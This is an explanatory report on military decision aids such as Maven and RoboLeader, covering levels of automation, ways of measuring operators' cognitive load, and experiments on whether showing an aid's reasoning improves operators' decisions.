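# Explanations, Cognitive Load and Adaptive Autonomy in Military Decision Aids

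## What is a military decision aid, and what does its operator do?

A military decision aid is software that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation, which the person can accept or reject. Armed forces use such software to pick out vehicles in drone footage, rank approaching aircraft by danger, manage groups of uncrewed vehicles and plan operations. The person who uses it, called the operator, may be a sergeant at a radar screen or a general approving a plan, and remains responsible for the decision. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were studying the main questions about this arrangement well before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of their vocabulary comes from work in the 1970s and 1980s on seabed vehicles, process plants and flight decks.

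A prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to label drone imagery. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The system is now used for logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article on the Pentagon's AI chief.

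### What the aids do

Maven became known for target identification. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the platform analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and marks possible targets, such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. The operator sees yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Another component proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. The same article reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for imagery and maps, claimed at a Palantir conference that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That figure does not show how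 many of the recommendations were right.

Threat ranking orders objects that a person or a machine has already identified. An air-defence aid might rank aircraft by speed, heading, height and distance from a defended site, so that the operator looks first at the one that could do harm soonest. The ranking is not a recommendation to shoot, but an operator short of time may never look at the aircraft ranked lowest.

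One person cannot watch several uncrewed vehicles at once. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reviews RoboLeader, a US Army Research Laboratory programme in which a software agent supervises the vehicles and a person supervises the agent. In the programme's later simulations, the operator looked after an uncrewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and a crewed vehicle in a convoy, while also watching for threats on all sides of the operator's own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, the agent suggested a change of route.

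Such a suggestion is a small "course of action", the military term for a proposed sequence of actions to achieve a commander's aim. Planning aids for a headquarters may set out movements, fires and supply for a whole operation, with alternatives for the staff to compare.

These jobs call for different kinds of advice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a founding paper on people and automatic systems, lists four kinds, taken from an earlier writer: advice on underlying causes, relative importance, available actions and how to carry out an action. Target identification is similar to the first, since it involves working out what produced a radar echo. Threat ranking is the second, and course-of-action planning covers the other two. The evidence for checking the advice also differs. An operator can check a label on an image against the image itself, but the only immediate check on a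 plan is the operator's own idea of what will happen next.

### Advising and acting

An aid that only gives advice has no effect on the battlefield until a person acts. Palantir relies on this when it says, in a statement reported by Newsmax, that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Other military systems are designed to act on their own. Barnes and colleagues describe a missile defence system that the operator can override until a critical moment, after which it engages the incoming missile by itself. They would also let an uncrewed vehicle avoid a collision without waiting for permission.

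Between pure advice and pure action there are many arrangements, and the usual way to order them dates from 1978. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. People then tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and the two MIT researchers proposed a scale to counter that notion, according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. The scale has ten levels of automation, or levels of autonomy in more recent usage. In the form that researchers now usually quote, they run:

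1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
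9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether it informs the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

At levels 2 to 4, the system gives advice. The missile-defence arrangement is level 6. The step from level 5 to level 6 changes little on the screen but has a large effect, because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does not respond, a level 5 system takes no action, while a level 6 system goes ahead.

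Even at level 5, an operator's approval can fall short of meaningful control. According to a NATO working group cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, meaningful control requires freedom of choice, a means of influencing the system, time to intervene, enough understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. Time may be the scarcest of these. Tom's Hardware reports that about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each recommendation would get 72 seconds. This figure combines two separate claims and illustrates the scale rather than any unit's practice.

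*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives two reasons why armed forces keep people in charge of such systems. There is ethical pressure over the use of deadly force, and AI systems are brittle, in that they can fail in surprising ways and an enemy can try to deceive them. AI has improved considerably since early 2024, but enemies still have strong reasons to try to deceive it. The study also describes pressure towards more autonomy, because people operating a growing number of robots may become overloaded and armed forces hope the machines can relieve them.

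### A level for each function

The ten-point scale mainly describes how an aid chooses and carries out an action. Level 4, for example, means that the aid suggests one option, but it doesn't indicate how the aid got its information. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation, from low to high.

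Suppose an operator watches a radar screen and classifies each track, the radar's running record of one moving object, as friendly or hostile. Working alone, the operator is right on 80% of tracks. An aid offers its own classification of every track and is right on 90%.

| Function | What happens in the radar case | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar sweeps the sky and joins its echoes into tracks without help | High |
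| Analysing information | The aid compares each track's speed, height and route with known patterns | High |
| Choosing | The aid suggests "friendly" or "hostile", and the operator accepts or rejects the suggestion | Middle |
| Acting | The operator enters the classification and passes it on | Low |

A designer can change one row and leave the rest alone. For example, if the aid entered its own label whenever ten seconds passed without an objection, the radar and the analysis would stay the same, but the operator would be vetoing labels instead of deciding them. If the aid instead removed every track it took for an airliner from the screen, the operator would still approve each remaining label by hand but could no longer correct the aid about the missing tracks.

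Maven, as the press describes it, resembles the radar aid in that detection is highly automated, software recommends weapons and a human gives final approval. Barnes and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman's work, consider information filtering well suited to automation, while choosing an action with important consequences usually requires human oversight. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but filtering can also have important consequences if it removes a track that matters, as with the missing airliner tracks.

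A designer cannot tell from any of this which level to pick. Critics faulted the 1978 scale for that, but O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the scale was never meant as design guidance. The level can also change during a task, and in adaptive autonomy the system itself initiates the change.

### What the operator has to do

Once the aid is running, part of the radar operator's job is to judge it. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which the person sets the goals, monitors the system and steps in when something looks abnormal.

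How well the operator does this depends partly on cognitive load, the demand that a task places on the operator's limited mental capacity. Researchers estimate it from the operator's own ratings, performance and bodily signals. An operator who handles ten radar tracks in a minute while listening to a radio has a much heavier load than one who handles ten in an hour. Performance also depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, a radar operator sees a track turn, recognizes that it has left the airliners' route and expects it to be over the coast in four minutes.

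Reliance means acting on the aid's advice or leaving a task to it. It differs from self-reported trust, since an operator may say they distrust the aid and still press "accept" every time. Ideally, operators would rely on the aid only when it is right, but they sometimes accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. In the radar case, the aid is the better classifier overall, with 90% accuracy, but it doesn't mark the tracks it gets wrong.

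An operator who has left a task to the machine for some time may lose the awareness and skill needed to take it back, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Researchers can study it by letting the automation fail. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The automation failed several times, and the experimenters assessed the resulting loss of performance.

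Bainbridge gave the classic account of why the problem arises. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks he or she could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

People monitor a display poorly when little happens on it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

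Taking over is also hard because skills fade with disuse. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time they must take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge observes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

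Bainbridge also identified a problem that applies directly to decision aids. An organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

The paper is an argument with examples, mostly from industrial plants, and it applies to some uses of decision aids better than others. A radar operator who classifies every track with the aid's suggestion alongside stays somewhat in practice. One who sees only the tracks that the aid cannot classify is much closer to the operator Bainbridge describes. "Impossible" is too strong for some checks, because a person can compare a yellow box with the lorry inside it at a glance, but it is about right for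 checking a prediction that rests on forty inputs.

Bainbridge proposed that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them using methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. The National Academies chapter similarly concludes that people and AI together are unlikely to outperform either alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its input, and control it in time.

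All of that requires information about the machine, which takes attention to read. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Barnes and colleagues report that in the RoboLeader simulations, short written reasons helped operators avoid misusing the agent's suggestions, while superfluous information hurt their performance. A line of reasons beside the word "hostile" helps the radar operator test the aid's advice, but reading it takes time that the operator could have spent on the next track.

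## How is cognitive load measured, and how does it affect decisions?

How much a short written explanation adds to an operator's cognitive load depends on what else the operator is doing. A radar operator who is listening to the radio may read it with little trouble, but one who is already reading text messages has to stop to read the explanation. Specialists explain the difference with multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from the late 1970s.

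### Tasks that compete

An earlier theory treated attention as a single pool of mental effort. On that view, two tasks should interfere according to how hard they are, whatever they involve. Experiments on doing two things at once produced results that a single pool could not explain. With some pairs of tasks, making one harder did no damage to performance on the other. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, recounts how he compared more than 50 such studies and came to think of attention as several separate resources. Tasks interfere most when they need the same ones. The theory separates resources along four dimensions:

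- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response.
- **Code:** spatial material, such as positions on a map, uses different resources from words.
- **Modality:** seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- **Visual channel:** focal vision reads text and recognises symbols, while ambient vision picks up orientation and movement across the whole visual field.

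Wickens wanted dimensions that matched both known divisions in the brain and choices a designer can make, such as whether a warning should be spoken or written.

He also gives a simple way to score a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 if the person does it automatically, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each dimension on which the two tasks compete, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose the radar operator is classifying a track (difficult, 2) while following a routine message (easy, 1). If the message comes by radio, the tasks share only the stage of perceiving and thinking, and the total is 4. If the same message appears as text on the screen, it is still easy, but the tasks also compete for vision in general and focal vision in particular, so the total is 6.

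Wickens and a colleague tested a slightly modified version of the model on data from a driving simulator. Drivers handled three levels of road difficulty while doing a second task, presented by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower display. Across these nine conditions, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the second task disrupted drivers' responses to hazards. It predicted lane-keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their lane-keeping at the expense of other things, and a single score for a pair of tasks does not show which one will suffer. The test was also small, with only nine conditions. Wickens recommends using the model to compare designs, because it cannot determine whether a given level of performance is acceptable.

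People often give their attention to the wrong task. A sudden sound can distract them from something more important. For example, a radio call might distract the radar operator just as the aid mislabels a track. People can also fixate on one display and neglect the rest, which specialists call cognitive tunnelling.

### Too much load and too little

As long as an operator has spare capacity, extra demand uses up some of it, and decisions need not get worse. Performance breaks down once demand exceeds capacity, a boundary specialists call the "red line". The red line explains overload well enough, but not why people with almost nothing to do also make mistakes.

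De Waard (1996), in *The measurement of drivers' mental workload*, used a model that covers both ends. It divides the range of possible demand into regions:

| Region | Condition of the operator | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| D | Drowsy, bored or sedated | Reduced |
| A1 | Below par, but compensating with extra effort | Holds up |
| A2 | Coping comfortably | Holds up |
| A3 | Busy, and compensating with extra effort | Holds up |
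| B | Too busy for extra effort to make up the difference | Falling |
| C | Overloaded | At its lowest |

The thesis defines workload as the ratio of a task's demand to the resources the person allocates to it. Workload can therefore rise because the task demands more or because the person allocates less to it. If a task demands 30 units and the operator allocates 60, the ratio is 0.5. If the operator's attention drifts and the allocation falls to 30, the ratio rises to 1, even though the task's demand has not changed.

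According to Young and Stanton (2002), in *Attention and automation*, underload of this kind can harm performance at least as much as overload. They argue that attentional capacity is malleable and shrinks when a task demands little. An operator who has watched a quiet screen for an hour would then have less capacity to take over when the automation fails. The theory remains open to doubt. *In search of the redline* (Young, 2021) raises the possibility that it applies only to automation. The paper also describes the thresholds, or "red lines", for both overload and underload as elusive, so a designer can't look up a safe range of load for a radar screen.

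Overload leads to errors and fatigue, while underload leads to missed signals and late responses. People also change how they work to avoid these problems. In several of the studies that de Waard reviews, drivers took longer to drive a route while handling a phone call or conversation, and slowing down gave them more time for each decision. A radar operator can't slow the aircraft down, so they have to save time elsewhere, most obviously by checking the aid's labels less.

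Performance looks much the same across the three A regions. An operator on the edge of region B may classify tracks as accurately as one who is coping comfortably, but lose accuracy when two more aircraft appear. Researchers therefore measure load separately from performance, in four main ways.

### Asking the operator

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which dates from the 1980s. Its manual, from NASA, sets out two steps. The operator rates a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure (the manual's "temporal demand"), own performance, effort and frustration. A high rating for performance means that the operator thinks it went badly. The operator then sees the six factors in pairs and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the load of the task. Six factors make 15 pairs. The number of times the operator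 picks a factor is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. With w for a weight and r for a rating, the score is:

load = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅ + w₆r₆) / 15

Here is how a radar operator might rate a busy half-hour, with invented numbers:

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
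| Own performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **990** |

The score is 990 / 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average of the ratings, which here would be about 52. The weighted score is higher because it excludes physical demand, which hardly matters to someone sitting at a screen.

*Weight watchers*, a paper on the weighting method, points out that operators have no direct way to say that two factors, such as mental demand and time pressure, are equally important. An operator whose choices are consistent will also always produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much the factors differ in importance. The lowest-ranked factor has a weight of 0, so its rating doesn't affect the score. In the example, the score would still be 66 if the operator had rated physical demand at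 90.

A larger weakness is that a single rating for half an hour of work cannot show which two minutes overloaded the operator. NASA's manual reports that ratings given afterwards agreed closely with ratings given during the task, but the people in those tests watched a replay to refresh their memories. An operator coming off a night shift usually has no replay and may not want to admit they struggled.

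### Testing for spare capacity

A researcher can also give the operator a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity. This method gives a reading every few seconds and does not depend on the operator's memory or honesty.

According to multiple resource theory, the choice of second task affects how much load is detected. Listening for a tone draws mostly on hearing, so an operator might respond promptly to every tone while falling behind on a crowded visual display. The extra task can also add to the load it is supposed to measure. De Waard's studies of driving partly avoided this added load by timing things drivers do anyway, such as checking their mirrors and reacting when the car ahead changes speed. On a radar watch, the equivalent might be the time an operator takes to acknowledge a routine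 radio call.

Response times can show something more specific, namely how efficiently a person handles two sources of information at once. The measure for this is the capacity coefficient. Suppose an operator can recognise an airliner either from the path of its track or from a line of text, and either one is enough for an answer. The researcher records response times with the track alone, with the text alone and with both. At a chosen moment, say two seconds after the display appears, some share of the trials is still unanswered. The negative natural logarithm of that share, H, measures how much processing the operator has completed by then. The coefficient compares the amount completed with both sources present to the sum for each source alone:

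C = H(both) / [H(track) + H(text)]

Suppose that, at a given point in a trial, the operator has yet to answer on half the trials with either source alone. Each H is then 0.69. If adding one source did not change how efficiently the operator handled the other, a quarter of the trials with both would be unanswered at that point, H(both) would be 1.39 and C would be 1. If 40% are unanswered instead, H(both) is 0.92 and C is about 0.66. The operator is still a little faster with both sources than with one, but handles each less efficiently when the other is present. A value above 1 would mean that each source made the operator more efficient at handling the other. Researchers use a different version of the formula when the operator must take in both sources before answering.

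The coefficient therefore distinguishes a display that only speeds the operator up somewhat from one that speeds the operator up as much as it should. In this form, it does not account for whether the answers were right. *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* (Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, 2019) applies the coefficient to displays that reveal more about how automation works. The paper demonstrates the method with data from one participant, which is too little to show how such displays affect operators in general.

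### Reading the body

Sensors can track cognitive load continuously without interrupting the operator. Researchers record heart rate and its variability, pupil size, blinking, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and blood oxygen in the brain (functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS). These signals can change while performance is still steady, so in principle they could show that an operator is losing spare mental capacity before the operator makes a mistake.

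These physiological measures all respond to things other than load. Pupils shrink in bright light, and hearts beat faster with exertion or fear. De Waard mentions heart rates of up to 160 beats a minute in studies of military flight, where pilots also endure extreme acceleration. No one could tell from the heart rate alone how much of it came from thinking.

The signals also don't generally show which mental resource is under strain. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) compared blinking with NASA-TLX ratings in simulated cockpit tasks. Blink counts correlated with all six ratings on a visual tracking task, but with none on a communications task, which made fewer visual demands. A monitor that relied on blinks might therefore detect overload in an operator with too many tracks to watch but miss it in one with too many radio calls to answer.

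### Calculating load from the task

A task model estimates cognitive load without sensors or questions. One such model, IMPRINT (the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), recurs in US military research. The US Army Research Laboratory developed it with a contractor. An analyst breaks a job into tasks and estimates how much each one demands of channels such as vision, hearing, thought and speech. For each moment, the software sums the demands of the tasks in progress and adds a penalty where they compete for the same resources. Wickens describes his 0-to-8 score as a simplified version of this kind of calculation. Designers can run such a model before the equipment exists, and they have used such models to help decide crew sizes.

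In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) used IMPRINT to estimate workload during a simulated cockpit task. The task combined four jobs: watching warning lights, answering the radio, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. The researchers calculated a workload score in advance for each of the 192 combinations of subtasks, so the simulator could look up the right score at any moment, display the load over the previous ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. They chose this method because they considered it technically infeasible, for now, to make automation act reliably on raw bodily signals.

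The projection worked because a scenario file specified what was about to happen. A real air-defence watch has no such file, although software could still count the tracks and messages already on the screen. The calculation also leaves out personal factors such as experience and fatigue, so a novice, a rested expert and an expert who has been awake for 20 hours all get the same score for the same tasks.

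### Why the measures disagree

In De Waard's car-phone study, two measures moved in opposite directions. Drivers on real roads did a difficult memory task over the phone. They reported more effort than in normal driving, but they also swerved less. Judged by lane-keeping alone, the phone call would have seemed to make driving easier. De Waard's explanation is that drivers normally tolerate some drifting, and that those on the phone tried harder and kept to their lane more closely. This is region A3, where effort rises and performance holds or improves.

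Added tasks reduced swerving, but alcohol and two and a half hours of driving increased it, as did more complex road surroundings. When de Waard combined the results for added tasks with those for complex surroundings, the two effects cancelled out and left no significant change, so treating both simply as "higher load" would have hidden both effects.

Measures of cognitive load disagree largely because they measure different things. A task model estimates demand, a questionnaire records how the work felt, a second task tests how much capacity is left over, and a sensor picks up some of the body's response. Suppose a novice and an expert classify the same ten tracks and both get all ten right. The task model gives them the same score, but the novice rates the load at 80 and the expert at 30. These results can all be correct. But to decide which of the two can take five more tracks, a commander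 needs to know their spare capacity, which neither the task model nor their accuracy shows.

### Training software to recognise load

Many researchers now hope to combine several signals with machine learning. They record people at work, attach a label such as "high load" or "low load" to each stretch of the recording, and train software to predict the label from the signals. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload Adaptive Systems* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025.

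The software can only learn what its labels contain, so it is limited by the weaknesses of the measure behind them. In 41 of the studies, researchers took the labels from the task, usually from its set difficulty or from how well people performed. In 21 they used self-reports such as NASA-TLX, and in the other 13 they used fixed rules, automatic grouping of the data or a mixture of methods. If every recording of the hard version of a task is labelled "high load", the software may learn to recognise the hard version and report high load even in experts who find it easy. If the label is one rating at the end of a session, the software can't learn which minutes were worst. In one of the reviewed studies, McKendrick and colleagues dealt with the first problem by estimating each person's ability along with the difficulty of the task, and their software made better predictions with those labels.

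Das and colleagues then compared studies that tested the software on the people it had trained on with studies that tested it on new people:

| | Same people as in training | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reporting accuracy | 44 | 13 |
| Average accuracy | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| Range | 64.9–99.7% | 66.6–98.7% |
| Share of studies above 90% | 38% | 8% |
| Share of studies below 80% | 27% | 54% |

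The gap of about five percentage points is only a rough guide, because the two columns come from different studies with different tasks and sensors. McKendrick and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since they tested one method both on people whose data had been used to train the software and on new people. The chance that the software ranked a high-load sample above a low-load one, where 0.5 is guesswork, was about 0.91 for the first group and 0.81 for the second. The highest accuracy for new people, 98.7%, came from ten male volunteers doing a simple memory task, in conditions very different from those in an operations room.

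A military system would have to work on whoever is on shift, and even 80% accuracy could leave most of its alarms false if overload is uncommon. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 out of every 100 short periods, and a monitor correctly classifies 80% of both overloaded and normal periods. It would detect 8 of the 10 overloaded periods and raise 18 false alarms in the other 90, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. At 86% accuracy, more than half would still be false. False alarms matter more if the system also takes over a task whenever it detects overload. Only seven of the 75 studies tested a system that responded to its own estimates while people were using it.

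A unit could record each operator's normal signals in advance and adjust the software to them, as Das and colleagues recommend. That should help with differences between people, but a change of task can reduce accuracy more than those differences do. In another reviewed study, by Zhao and colleagues, software tested on people it had trained on was 95.3% accurate when task difficulty stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 72.2% when the difficulty changed, and to 53.8% when the same people did a different task.

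## Does seeing a machine's reasoning improve an operator's decisions?

Suppose a radar operator hears on the radio that an airliner with a sick passenger is diverting to a coastal airport. A minute later, the decision aid labels a track "hostile". If the aid shows that the label is based on the track leaving the airliners' route, the operator can guess that the aid has no information about the diversion, and reject the label. Without that explanation, the operator cannot tell whether the label already accounts for the diversion.

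The basic case for transparency is that operators make better decisions when they can see a machine's reasoning. Transparency means how much the interface shows of the machine's state, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Experiments, most of them simulations with students or members of the public, partly support this case. Showing an aid's reasons often helps people make better use of its advice, but it less reliably helps them catch the aid's mistakes. Adding more information on top of the reasons can make decisions worse.

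### What an interface can show

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, which many military experiments have used since. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, sets out its three levels. They follow the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating), except that the thing the operator needs to be aware of is the machine. For one suggestion in the radar case, they might look like this:

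| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and proposed action | "Comparing track 12 with known flight patterns. Suggested label: hostile." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Left the airliners' route two minutes ago. Descending. Faster than a light aircraft." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes | "Will cross the coast in four minutes on this heading." |
| 3 | Uncertainty | "Height readings are poor at this range, so the track may be flying level." |

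The model puts predictions and uncertainty together at level 3, but experimenters often add them separately. They also usually make the levels cumulative, so a display with predictions also includes the reasons. Chen and colleagues did not claim that every operator needs every level. Someone short of time might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, although Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. For the radar operator, that display would read "hostile, crosses the coast in four minutes". The operator could see how urgent the decision is but could not check whether the label is right.

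### Two kinds of correct decision

An operator can be right by accepting correct advice or by rejecting wrong advice. A display may help with only one of these, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. Accepting wrong advice is the usual sign of what researchers call complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that seems to be doing well.

In a study by Mercado and colleagues (2016), participants supervised several uncrewed vehicles and received missions along with a commander's intent. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants weighed the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, then chose a plan. The most basic display showed only the plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered. The fullest also showed uncertainty, with statements such as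 "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

According to Bhaskara, participants who saw the agent's reasons accepted 87% of its correct recommendations and rejected 67% of its wrong ones, which was 11 and 12 percentage points more than those who saw only the plan. Adding statements about uncertainty mainly helped people catch mistakes, raising the rejection of wrong recommendations to 81% but the acceptance of correct ones to only 89%.

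How much this matters depends on how often the aid is wrong. The table below applies Mercado's rates to 100 radar tracks, first with an aid that is right on 90% of them and then with one right on 60%. The calculation is only illustrative, since people would probably behave differently with a better or worse aid.

| What the operator sees | Correct labels, aid 90% right | Correct labels, aid 60% right |
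|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 74 | 68 |
| Suggestion and reasons | 85 | 79 |
| Suggestion, reasons and uncertainty | 88 | 86 |
| Anything, but the operator accepts every suggestion | 90 | 60 |

An operator who sees everything does far better with the weaker aid than that aid does alone, but slightly worse with the stronger aid than someone who accepts its every label without looking. Good displays narrow the shortfall with the stronger aid, but operators can outperform a good aid only if they reject very little of its correct advice.

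In Mercado's experiment, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. A real aid that mislabels a track because it misread the height will probably also give the wrong height as one of its reasons, and the experiment cannot show how people would cope with that.

Stowers and colleagues used a similar task. In their early 2016 report, participants saw reasons alone, reasons with predictions, or reasons with predictions and uncertainty. They accepted correct advice most often with the fullest display, but also rated that display the least usable. Bhaskara points out that the report lacked the statistics needed to tell whether these differences were more than chance. Their 2020 journal paper also found that transparency led people to use the agent's advice more accurately.

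### How much reasoning to show

The US Army's RoboLeader experiments tested whether an agent can reveal too much. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two that used the simulated convoy described earlier. Participants also handled messages from a commander. Some participants saw only RoboLeader's suggestion to change route. Others also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the suggestion, the reason and how old the report behind it was, such as one hour.

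In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reason made them less complacent. Seeing the time of the report as well made them more complacent again, and their performance suffered. The time was accurate but hard to interpret. If a report of fog is an hour old, the fog may have cleared or thickened, and the display didn't help participants work out which. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent.

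In Bhaskara's account of the RoboLeader results, seeing the agent's reason led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions but did not change how many correct ones they rejected. Participants who saw the reason alone trusted the agent least, and those who also saw the time trusted it most. Designers who relied on the trust questionnaire would therefore have picked the display that led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

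In the second experiment, participants could see possible events on both routes. The agent's reason had little effect on complacency, probably because participants could already compare the routes themselves. Differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the time of the report still seemed to do some harm.

Other experiments from this period also found that showing people more information did not always help. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had people monitor a robotic squad member and paused the simulation to ask what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Adding predictions to the robot's reasons improved answers to the last two questions, but the improvement was no longer clear once the display also showed uncertainty. In one of Wright's earlier experiments, from 2015, people planned a route for a team of soldiers with a robot. They used more fuel when they saw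 reasons and predictions than when they saw reasons alone.

These results seem to conflict with Mercado's, where showing uncertainty helped. The content of the added information may explain some of the difference. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" points to a specific weakness in a plan that depends on speed, so the participant knows what to reconsider. The time of a report gives no such guidance. Designers should probably consider what the operator could do differently after reading each extra line.

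### Better at agreeing, no better at catching errors

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions in which they chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, each with a percentage weight. Rain and other conditions on the route raised or lowered a vehicle's scores on these factors. An aid called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

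With low transparency, the display showed how much importance the aid gave each factor. With high transparency, it also showed which conditions the aid had included, how much it had added or subtracted for each, and the resulting scores. The aid's mistakes were omitting a condition or miscalculating its effect, and the high-transparency display made them visible. For example, if the aid omitted rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the aid's graph.

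High transparency led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice, even though the evidence of the error was on the screen. The researchers suggest that people may not examine such information closely enough to check the advice. They also had a reason not to treat every error as decisive, because in 10% of the missions where the aid was right, it had made a mistake that did not change the answer.

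The paper describes the result in the language of signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice (sensitivity, written d′) from their general tendency to agree (bias, written c). If H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. In an invented example, a radar operator accepts 80% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. If seeing the machine's reasons raises acceptance of correct labels to 90% and leaves acceptance of wrong ones at 40%, d′ rises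 to 1.53 and c falls to −0.51.

The operator in this example is now more sensitive and more biased towards agreeing, the same pattern that Tatasciore and colleagues found. They reasonably warn that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. But a change in c does not by itself mean that people accept more wrong advice, and the rate at which people rejected it in their experiment did not measurably change. An experiment that Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021 is better evidence of harm, because people rejected less of the wrong advice when they saw more of the aid's reasoning.

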